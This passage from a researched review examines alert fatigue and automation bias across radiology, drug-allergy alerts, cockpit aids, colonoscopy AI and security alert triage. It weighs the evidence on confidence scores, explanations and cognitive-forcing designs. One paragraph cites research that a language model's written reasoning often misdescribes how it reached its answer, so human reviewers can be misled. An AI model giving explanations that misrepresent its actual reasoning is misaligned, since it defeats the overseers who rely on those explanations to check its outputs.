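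Experience does not remove the problem. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe showed expert readers of mammograms (breast X-rays) the same cancers in two settings. The experts missed 30% in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% in a set where it was common, according to HealthManagement.org's *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. People may miss even rarer targets more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

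In alert review, the detector's precision corresponds to the share of images with a target. True cases are far more common among the alerts than in the raw data, which helps the reviewer. But on the example network they still make up less than 2% of alerts, close to the level at which Wolfe's participants missed 30% of targets. In the exercise by Moosmann and colleagues, a third of the cases were real threats, so the analysts may have done better than they would on an ordinary day. Applying the findings on rare targets to alerts is an extrapolation, because those experiments used pictures, and reading log entries is a different task.

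The effect has proved hard to remove. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list remedies that failed, including a forced delay before answering and live feedback on which parts of the screen the person had not yet looked at. They had 102 students search for a letter T among L shapes, with a T on 10% of the screens. When they added 50 test screens, all or half of which contained a T, and told students afterwards whether a T had been present, the students found more of the Ts on the ordinary screens, and false alarms stayed rare.

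In later experiments with two possible targets, T and O, the benefit for each target depended on how often it appeared in the test cases. The students' eye movements suggested that they had learned to look towards shapes resembling the more frequent test target, rather than to search more thoroughly overall. Airport security software already runs similar tests by projecting fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags. A security team that planted simulated attacks in its queue could expect to get better at noticing similar attacks, but perhaps not unfamiliar ones.

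### Drug alerts and wearable monitors

Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, found that prescribers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 drug-allergy alerts they received in 2023. Each alert halted the order until the prescriber accepted it or chose a reason for overriding it. Patients who triggered at least one alert triggered an average of 11. Override rates for drug-allergy alerts elsewhere range from 44% to 97%, according to a systematic review that Masud and colleagues cite. For alerts about interactions between drugs, Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu (2026), in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, report override rates consistently above 90%.

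Most of the Birmingham alerts do look unnecessary. Only 9.7% were for the drug recorded as the patient's allergen, and the rest were for a related drug. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug that triggered the alert, and in 52% the hospital had given it after someone recorded the allergy. A doctor who knows a patient has taken codeine several times without trouble has good reason to dismiss a warning about it.

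However, prescribers overrode alerts almost as often when there was no record of the patient having received the drug (98.8%) as when there was one (98.9%). If they were judging each alert on its merits, they should have overridden fewer of those without a record. The severity of the recorded reaction also made little difference, as they overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others. Masud and colleagues suggest that overriding may have become automatic. The rates fit that suggestion but do not prove it, because patients may have taken a drug safely at another hospital, and a recorded allergy to a related drug is often weak evidence of danger.

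Xie, Liu and He (2026) argue in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* that researchers should measure patient-monitor alarms separately from drug warnings and reminders, because the two kinds of alert come from different signals and call for different actions. When a monitor alarm sounds, the nurse goes to the bed, silences the alarm or leaves it ringing, and there is often no form on which to record an override.

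Hospitals are now using wearable sensors to extend this kind of monitoring to ordinary wards. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (Shaw, Shaw and Janes, 2026) reviews 67 studies of such devices. The devices helped staff recognise deterioration earlier, but their effects on transfers to intensive care and length of stay were inconsistent. The review lists alarm overload and alert fatigue among the difficulties the devices cause for nurses. But it does not grade the quality of the studies, and it cannot show how much attention nurses lost.

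### What an override rate can show

Hospitals and researchers often measure alert fatigue by the override rate, since the software records it automatically. But an override may be correct. Suppose two doctors each receive 1,000 alerts, 11 of which call for a change to the prescription, and each doctor accepts 11. Both have an override rate of 98.9%, even if one accepts exactly the right alerts and the other clicks at random and usually catches none of them.

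Changes in the rate are just as hard to interpret. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. The pharmacists may have become more attentive, but the rate could also have fallen without any change in their behaviour. If they override 93 of every 100 alerts, and the hospital removes 50 that they always overrode, they will override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%.

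The reasons doctors enter are not much help either. In Birmingham, the most common, given for 43% of overrides, was "Interaction noted, will take precautions". Physicians there told the researchers informally that they often expect the alert and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default. One of the junior doctors in Australia said nobody had taught them how to respond, so they chose whatever seemed to make sense.

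Newton and colleagues also found that some doctors did not feel fatigued by alerts they could recognise and clear at once, and some found such an alert useful because it prompted a moment's thought. Others felt worn out by alerts that took a long time to interpret, and a count of overrides might never show this. Newton and colleagues recommend asking clinicians about their experience as well as logging their clicks. Self-reports help measure how tired people feel, but a doctor who has stopped noticing an alert cannot report having missed it.

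The most direct evidence comes from studies in which experts review patients' charts and judge whether each override was appropriate. Ancker and colleagues cite one such study of interactions with warfarin, a blood thinner. The only factor it linked to inappropriate overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time. This is better evidence of overload than any override rate because it concerns mistaken overrides specifically. But chart review is slow, and Ancker and colleagues could not do it for their own data, so they warn that lowering the override rate would not necessarily lower the rate of inappropriate overrides.

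### Is it reasonable to ignore them?

On one view, people who learn that most alerts are false are right to respond less, because compliance should depend on precision. The eight analysts with 1,018 alerts and time for only 288 must leave 730 unopened whatever their attitude, and a doctor who spent longer on each drug warning would have less time for patients. The fault lies in the detector's precision and the number of alerts it sends, so the term "fatigue" is misleading because it suggests a weakness in the person.

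The argument justifies ignoring the alerts that are least likely to matter, but not treating all alerts alike. Prescribers in Birmingham could often have told from the recorded reaction whether they were risking a rash or anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction that can kill, yet they overrode the two kinds of alert at almost the same rate. If they did so automatically, they were ignoring useful information along with the noise. Masud and colleagues cite research that links inappropriate overrides to a six-fold increase in the risk of harm from a drug.

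Learned distrust can also outlast its cause. Someone who no longer opens a type of alert gets no new evidence about its precision, so they may be slow to notice if engineers improve the detector.

The person who saves time by ignoring an alert is also rarely the one harmed if the alert was true. In June 2009, a Washington Metro train hit another that had stopped on the line, killing nine people. A faulty track circuit had failed to detect the stopped train. The control system generated alerts about such faults, but there were about 8,000 a week, or nearly 50 an hour. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that so many alarms would have thoroughly desensitised the dispatchers. A dispatcher could reasonably bet that any particular alert was safe to ignore, but the passengers bore the risk.

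## Why do people accept a wrong flag, or trust a silent machine?

The dispatchers in Washington had learned to disregard their alerts. People also make the opposite mistake and trust a machine too much. Psychologists call this automation bias and divide it into two errors. In a *commission error*, a person acts on a wrong flag without checking it, or despite evidence against it, as when a nurse treats a healthy patient because of a faulty reading. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a nurse walks past a patient struggling to breathe because no alarm has sounded.

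### Flying with an unreliable assistant

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Skitka describes the procedure in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. These events occurred 100 times over eight sessions of about eight minutes each.

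Half of the students had a computer aid that announced events and gave instructions. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six (3%). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

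The evidence is stronger for omission errors, because the unaided group shows how rarely people missed those events without an aid. The 65% rate of following wrong instructions has no such comparison, because people without the aid received no wrong instructions to follow. The tendency to follow wrong advice may also not be specific to machines. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment that gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

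The students did not think the aid was infallible. On average they estimated that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. Those who said the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map tended to make more errors of both kinds. But they said this in a questionnaire after the flights, so they may have been explaining their behaviour in hindsight.

Despite these errors, the aid improved overall performance. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it worked properly, and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. Each failure therefore lowered the score about four times as much as each correct prompt raised it. If students behaved the same way however often the aid failed, it would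 stop being useful at a failure rate of about 20%.

That figure is only a rough guide, because people would probably grow warier of a worse aid. It also weights all events equally, but in a real cockpit, shutting down a healthy engine is a much worse mistake than forgetting a radio call.

According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), researchers reminded professional pilots before a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco that they could check five other indicators of an engine fire. During the flight, the alert system falsely reported a fire, and virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the alert message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running.

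In a later experiment by Skitka, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. The pairs made about as many omission and commission errors as the students working alone. However, the co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems, so they did not give the aid their full attention. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

### Where attention goes

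In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed both errors largely to how people divide their attention. *Complacency* is checking a machine too little, usually because it has seemed reliable. They argued that people with several things to do pay less attention to whatever the machine appears to be handling. As long as nothing goes wrong, checking less has no penalty, so people check even less. Noticing a failure interrupts this pattern for a while, but trust gradually returns.

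In the reviewed studies, people became complacent mainly when they had other tasks to do by hand at the same time. Complacency affected experts as well as beginners, and practice did not remove it. People noticed more failures when a machine's reliability varied than when it stayed constant.

Attention explains omission errors more simply than commission errors. Someone who follows a wrong flag may not have looked at the contrary evidence, or may have looked without taking it in. But they may also have understood the evidence and trusted the machine over it. Putting the gauge next to the message can help an operator who didn't look, but it will do little for one who read the gauge and still believed the machine.

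Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study that supports the idea that attention plays a role. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. How they looked at the images changed only when the AI's prompts were wrong. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusually high share of AI errors.

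The flight experiment fits the theory less well. If the aid had let students shift their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have tracked the target better than the unaided group, but there was no significant difference. The aided students also did not report making less effort.

A missed failure doesn't prove that someone was complacent. A person monitoring a dozen displays can't watch them all at once, and will miss some failures even with the best possible routine. To show complacency, researchers need evidence that more checking was possible and worth the effort. The flight experiment provides some evidence, since students without the aid caught nearly all the events that students with it missed.

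### Does experience protect people?

Experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong suggestions in a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez recounts. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. With each mammogram they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

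| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of the ratings wrong. The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones rather than with no suggestion, so it can't show how many errors the suggestions caused. Some of those mammograms might have been hard to rate anyway. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the ratings.

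Experience seems to have protected readers more in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025). Nine readers examined brain scans from 20 cases for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall), once with AI and once without. In some cases the AI had flagged an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23.3% when they saw its false flag. The share fell from 60% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers.

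Each of these percentages comes from only 30 readings, so the very experienced group's perfect resistance could be partly luck. The type of flag may also matter. Some of the AI's false flags marked harmless variations in the shape of an artery, which an expert can recognise by looking at the place marked. A BI-RADS rating sums up a judgement about the image, so it is harder to check this way.

Training in AI did not make doctors immune to its errors either. Sánchez reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Some received suggestions from a language model with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of six written cases, and they reasoned less accurately than doctors who received unaltered suggestions. Since everyone had taken the course, we cannot tell from the trial whether the course reduced the effect.

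These experiments show how people behave when a machine is wrong, but not whether they are better off with the machine overall. The best evidence Sánchez cites on that question is a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 participants. Readers supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual method in which two people read every scan, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Cancers that came to light between screening rounds were no more common with AI. Some readers may well have overlooked cancers that the AI missed, but the trial's results include those misses at the rate they occur in practice, and readers with AI still found more cancers.

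### Losing the skill to check

Using a machine may also weaken the skills people need to catch its mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator, who must watch the automated process and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching for something that rarely happens. They also lose manual skills they don't use, and they stop learning about the process by running it. Yet taking over in an unusual situation requires more skill than normal running does. A more reliable machine makes this worse because it gives the operator less practice.

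Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the same thing happens to people who supervise AI agents, although they describe the evidence as still emerging.

In medicine, the most direct evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks possible adenomas on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly used this AI performed without it.

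Sánchez describes a study of records from four Polish centres, covering the three months before AI arrived and the three months after. The study compared only colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the AI arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients.

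The study was observational, with no random assignment of doctors or patients, so other changes between the two periods could have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced. The doctors may have had less time for each patient.

The increase also raises a question about which patients the doctors examined without AI. Only 648 of the 1,382 later procedures were done without it. If doctors tended to use AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, the detection rate among the others would have fallen without any loss of skill. The drop remained after a statistical adjustment. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills endoscopists* reports that this adjustment identified age and sex as other factors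 in detection, but it can't account for differences that nobody recorded.

Even if the AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have become less careful in examinations without it rather than less able, and a reminder might be enough to restore their old performance. A three-month follow-up can't show whether the change would last, and the results may not apply to other tasks. Budzyń and colleagues concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection without it.

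The AI does help while it is running. Sánchez cites a randomised trial of 685 patients in which it raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A clinic that always used it could therefore find more adenomas even if its doctors' unaided skills declined. The decline would matter when the system was unavailable, or when it missed something the doctor would once have noticed.

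### Ignoring alerts and trusting silence

People can distrust a detector's alerts and trust its silence at the same time, so alert fatigue, which involves too little trust in a machine, can coexist with automation bias, which involves too much. On the example network with a million events a day, about 98% of the detector's alerts are false, but it misses only two attacks a day, or about one in every 500,000 events. An analyst who learns from experience will come to doubt the alerts and trust the silence, and on any single event either judgment is likely to be right.

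But analysts can still trust the silence of a much worse detector, because attacks are rare, as Axelsson pointed out. If this one missed ten of the 20 attacks, only about one in 100,000 of the events it didn't flag would be an attack, and no analyst could notice the difference in daily work.

People don't always trust a silent alarm. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, students apparently kept checking the gauge while the alarm was silent, even though it never missed a failure. But failures were common there and checking was quick, whereas a security analyst can't look through a million events in case one is an attack.

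People have more reason to follow a flag when most of the earlier ones were right. In the flight simulator, 94% of the aid's instructions were correct, and students followed 65% of the wrong ones. In the study by Dixon and colleagues, 56% of the alarms were correct, and students agreed with about a third of the false ones. Prescribers in Birmingham, who mostly saw warnings of little value, overrode nearly all of them. The three tasks were too different for a precise comparison, but one would expect this pattern if people learn from how often their alerts are right.

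How easily a person can check a flag matters as well as its precision. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when it points to something specific that the doctor can quickly inspect, such as a spot on a scan. Checking a suggested diagnosis for a complicated case, by contrast, may take as much thought as making the diagnosis from scratch. The studies in his review did not test this hypothesis.

When checking is hard, people may also reject good advice. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, 50 doctors worked through complex written cases, some with access to GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. Those with access had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without, although the model alone scored 92%. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or asked the model the wrong questions, but the trial did not measure which.

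A hospital doctor could therefore make all of these errors in one afternoon. She might dismiss an allergy warning because the last fifty were pointless, assume that two drugs are safe together because no warning appeared, and accept an AI system's mistaken reading of a scan because she is not a radiologist and has no quick way to check it.

| Conditions | Error they encourage |
|---|---|
| Most alerts are false, and one click clears them | Dismissing a true alert |
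| True cases are rare, and nobody examines what the machine leaves unflagged | Missing what the machine missed |
| The machine is usually right, and another task competes for attention | Acting on a wrong flag, or missing what the machine missed |
| Checking a flag takes time or skill that the person lacks | Acting on a wrong flag, or sometimes rejecting a correct one |

Reducing one of these errors can make another more common. Suppose the network's security team raised the detector's threshold until 94% of its alerts were true. Analysts would have good reason to take alerts seriously again, but they would probably accept more of the remaining false ones, and the detector would miss more attacks. The change could still be worthwhile overall, as the aid was for the students in the flight simulator, as long as no single missed attack was disastrous.

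## Does telling operators more about the machine improve their judgement?

Changing a detector's threshold changes how often operators see false alarms, but it doesn't help them recognise one. An obvious remedy is to tell operators that machines make mistakes, how often theirs does, how confident it is about a particular case, or why it flagged that case. Researchers have tried all of these, mostly on students and paid online participants.

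Better judgement means accepting more of the correct flags and fewer of the false ones. Information that makes operators trust every flag slightly more, or slightly less, does not achieve this, because it reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

### Warnings and stated error rates

In Skitka's flight simulator, a general lesson on automation bias made students less likely to follow the computer aid's wrong instructions but no better at noticing what it missed.

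One likely reason is that a wrong instruction gives a forewarned student something to check. When the aid misses an event, the student gets no cue and can catch it only by watching the gauges constantly, which is the work the aid was supposed to save.

An exact error rate is more informative than a warning, but it also applies equally to every case. About 94% of the aid's instructions were correct, so a student who rejected 6% of them at random would reject roughly 16 correct instructions for every wrong one. Knowing the error rate could help the student decide how much checking was worthwhile, but the student could identify the wrong instructions only by checking the gauges.

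People don't always make full use of what they know about a machine either. Some of the students Dixon and colleagues tested knew that their system's only errors were false alarms, yet they apparently kept checking the gauge when the alarm was silent.

A more specific approach is to state the machine's accuracy for each type of case. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment in which participants saw an AI system's answer and, in some cases, how accurate it was on that type of case. The same set-up served for several tasks, including these two:

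| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If the person's errors and the AI's were independent, someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right about 95% of the birds (1 − 0.19 × 0.27) and 88% of the reviews (1 − 0.45 × 0.27). Participants came close to this with the birds, but with the reviews they did worse than the AI alone.

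Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. That would explain the results, but the percentages don't separate participants who saw the accuracy figures from those who didn't, so we can't tell from them whether seeing the figures helped.

### Practice with failures

A trainer can let people see a machine fail instead of telling them that it does. Bahner and colleagues tested this in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), using a simulated process-control task in which an aid diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Participants who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the evidence before accepting its advice. However, it was unclear whether the training was enough to stop people from acting on a wrong diagnosis.

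Parasuraman and Manzey argued that trust gradually returns after a failure. If so, the effect of one training session would wear off, and operators would need to experience failures regularly. Those failures might also have to resemble the ones that matter, as the test targets did in the experiments by Becker and colleagues.

### Confidence scores and graded alarms

Unlike a general error rate, a confidence score varies from case to case. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested one with 1,626 online participants. Some judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, and others answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers picked cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes.

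When participants saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, they judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly. People working alone got 82% right, and the AI alone got 84%. Participants who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence also did better than either people or the AI alone on the book reviews and the law questions.

The AI was wrong about 7 of the 25 beer reviews on which it was less confident, but only 1 of the other 25. Someone who accepted all its answers in the confident half would get 24 right. If they judged the other half without the AI's help, at the usual 82% accuracy, they would get another 20.5 right, for a total of 44.5 out of 50, or 89%, the same as the participants scored. The exact match is probably a coincidence, since reviews that confuse an AI may also be harder for people, but the calculation shows how a confidence score could produce a gain of this size.

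No group saw the recommendation without the score, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from the score. Participants also learned after every review whether they had been right, which security analysts rarely do.

A confidence score is useful only if it is *calibrated*, meaning that about 90% of the cases marked "90%" turn out to be true. The AI's original scores were not calibrated, so Bansal and colleagues corrected them against a separate set of reviews before the experiment. A security team would have to make the same correction using verdicts from its own queue, and repeat it when the network changed.

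A graded alarm gives similar information in coarser steps, such as red for a probable attack and amber for a possible one. Suppose 100 of the example network's 1,018 alerts were red, including 15 real attacks, and the other 918 were amber, including 3 real attacks. The eight analysts have time for 288 alerts, so they could open every red one and 188 amber ones. They would review about 15.6 of the 18 attacks on average, compared with about 5 if they opened alerts at random.

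The detector's overall precision would still be 1.8%, but the analysts would do better because they would know where to look first. However, only one amber alert in about 300 would be real, so analysts might soon stop opening them.

### Explanations

An explanation should let the operator judge whether the machine had a good reason for its answer. Bansal and colleagues gave some participants explanations as well as the AI's recommendation and confidence score. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that most influenced the AI, and for the law questions it was a short written argument.

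None of these explanations made participants significantly more accurate than the confidence score alone. On the beer reviews, participants scored 88% with highlighted words and 89% without. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, because they made people more likely to agree with it in both cases.

For the book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5% even when the answer was wrong. Most people could see those mistakes for themselves, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that this taught them to rely on the AI less.

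Better explanations did not solve the problem. Highlights chosen by one of the researchers produced no significant improvement over those chosen by the software. Another version showed the strongest evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI's uncertain recommendations less often, but they were no more accurate overall. When they doubted the AI, they still had to work out the right answer themselves.

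Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found a similar result with hospital clinicians, who diagnosed patients with help from AI models, some of them deliberately biased. Showing the clinicians which parts of an X-ray had influenced a model did little to protect them from its wrong answers.

Vasconcelos and colleagues found more benefit in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the effort of doing the task themselves. Many explanations take so much effort to check that people accept the answer without checking it. The researchers used mazes, where tracing a marked route can be much easier than finding one, and found that explanations could reduce overreliance without any added measure to force people to think.

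Highlighted words in a beer review don't have this advantage, because the participant can only check whether they reflect the writer's opinion by reading the review, which is the original task. In an alert queue, a message that a machine contacted an unusual number of others is also of limited help, because an attacker and a legitimate scanner would both do that. But an analyst can confirm the statement "this address belongs to your own vulnerability scanner" with one search of the device database.

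These experiments predate today's language models, which can write a fluent explanation for almost any alert. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite research showing that a model's written reasoning often does not accurately describe the computation that produced its answer. A reviewer could therefore find the reasoning sound even though it had little to do with why the model raised the alert.

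Conklin and colleagues also point out that such reasoning arrives faster than anyone can read it. They are concerned with sailors who would monitor a submarine's network while handling its combat systems, and who would have the least time to read during the most dangerous moments. Their paper proposes a design and reports no experiment, but the concern follows from the argument about effort, because a longer explanation can take more effort to check.

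### Making people think before they see the answer

If people accept advice because checking is tiresome, a designer could make it harder to accept advice without thinking. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of doing this with 199 online participants. Each participant looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

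In the ordinary designs, participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. One of these designs also showed a confidence message when the AI was unsure, which made no significant difference. In the three other designs, which the researchers call *cognitive forcing functions*, participants had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it.

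| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI gave wrong advice, forcing people to think made them less likely to follow it and more than three times as likely to find the right answer. They still did far worse on those questions than people who had no AI.

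Overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the table implies that people were right about 72% of the time when they saw correct advice at once, and about 67% of the time with cognitive forcing. They lost almost as much by resisting correct advice as they gained by resisting wrong advice. That trade-off is worthwhile where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

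The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. The experiment therefore supports making people think in some way, but it does not show that recording a judgement first works better than the other designs.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). Across the study, people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when its advice was wrong. An organisation that chose the design its staff preferred could easily choose the less safe one.

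The benefit was also uneven. Among people who enjoy mental effort, the share who got both the ingredient and its replacement right despite wrong advice rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, but this increase was not statistically significant.

How much a delay slows operators depends on how long a review normally takes. If each of the 101,492 allergy alerts at the Birmingham hospital had imposed a 30-second wait, prescribers would have spent about 846 hours waiting in a year, mostly over warnings that they had good reason to dismiss. The eight security analysts spend ten minutes on each alert, so an extra 30 seconds would cut the number they can review in a day from 288 to 274.

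Alert review also limits what a judgement-first design can do. A radiologist can read a whole scan before seeing the AI's output, but an analyst only looks at an event because the detector has flagged it. The software could hide the severity label and the explanation until the analyst had recorded a view, but the analyst would still know that the detector had flagged the event.

### When does a person with AI beat both?

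The results of individual experiments depend heavily on the task, so it helps to look at many together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two combined.

In the analysis, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples.

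The second comparison is strict because nobody knows in advance which of the two will do better, and when they are nearly equal, luck inflates the score of whichever comes out ahead. The comparison is also irrelevant where law or safety rules out leaving the decision to the machine. But a team that adds a person to improve accuracy needs to know whether the person improves it.

The effect of combining people with AI depended mostly on which was better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so people who were worse than the AI had many chances to overrule it wrongly.

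Neither explanations nor confidence scores had a significant effect on average, so adding an explanation is not a dependable way to improve decisions. Both could still be useful in some cases, because the experiments varied widely and a good explanation in one could offset a bad one in another.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated this analysis for generative AI, such as language models. AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes only from the minority of experiments that also tested the AI alone.

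This time explanations were linked to a larger gain over people alone. That might mean language models give more useful explanations than older systems did. But the experiments by Bansal and colleagues suggest that explanations may just make people agree with the AI more often. If the AI is usually better than the person, accuracy will then rise even if people are no better at spotting its mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues describe this part of their analysis as exploratory and warn that it can't establish causes.

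The update also linked better results to having the person and the AI handle different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments of this kind, too few to draw a conclusion. In alert review, by contrast, the person usually repeats a judgement that the detector has already made. An analyst who asks whether an unusual event has an innocent cause is doing a different part of the work, probably one where people who know the organisation still have an advantage.

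### Evidence from security teams

Few studies test these ideas on security analysts. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) compares three ways of presenting a detector's confidence, but it simulates the analysts with fixed rules applied to a public dataset of network traffic. Under the basic display, a simulated analyst escalates an alert if its score is at least 50%. The threshold is 70% under a display of uncorrected confidence, and 9.1% (1/11) under the proposed display, which uses calibrated scores and weights a missed attack ten times as heavily as a false alarm.

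With one of the two detectors, the proposed display reduced missed attacks from 27,400 to 77, while false alarms rose from 12,034 to 18,007. The improvement follows largely from the escalation rule, because a simulated analyst who escalates all alerts scored above 9.1% will miss far fewer attacks than one who escalates only those above 50%, regardless of what the display shows. The proposed display also includes a safety feature that escalates any alert scored between 45% and 55%, but it can never change a decision because those alerts are already above 9.1%.

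The simulation shows how much a badly chosen threshold can worsen results, but not whether real analysts would follow the display's recommendation or how they would cope with the roughly 33,000 additional escalations. Chowdhury and Tanvir plan to test the displays on 40 people in future work.

In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) examined 3,090 queries sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024 by 45 analysts at eSentire, a company that monitors other firms' networks. The largest group of queries, 31%, concerned computer commands, and many of these asked what a command did. Another 22% asked for help with writing, such as making an incident report clearer. Only about 4% asked for a verdict on whether something was malicious.

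Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer evidence they can interpret to a ready-made recommendation. That may be true, but analysts had little reason to ask this model for a recommendation, because it lacked most of the evidence. It had no access to eSentire's internal systems or the internet, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data.

The 4% also counts only explicit requests. When an analyst asked what a command did, GPT-4 often pointed out suspicious behaviour and recommended next steps, so analysts got something close to a verdict without asking. The study did not measure whether they accepted these suggestions, or whether their decisions became faster or more accurate. It followed volunteers at a single company, and one of them submitted about 600 of the queries.

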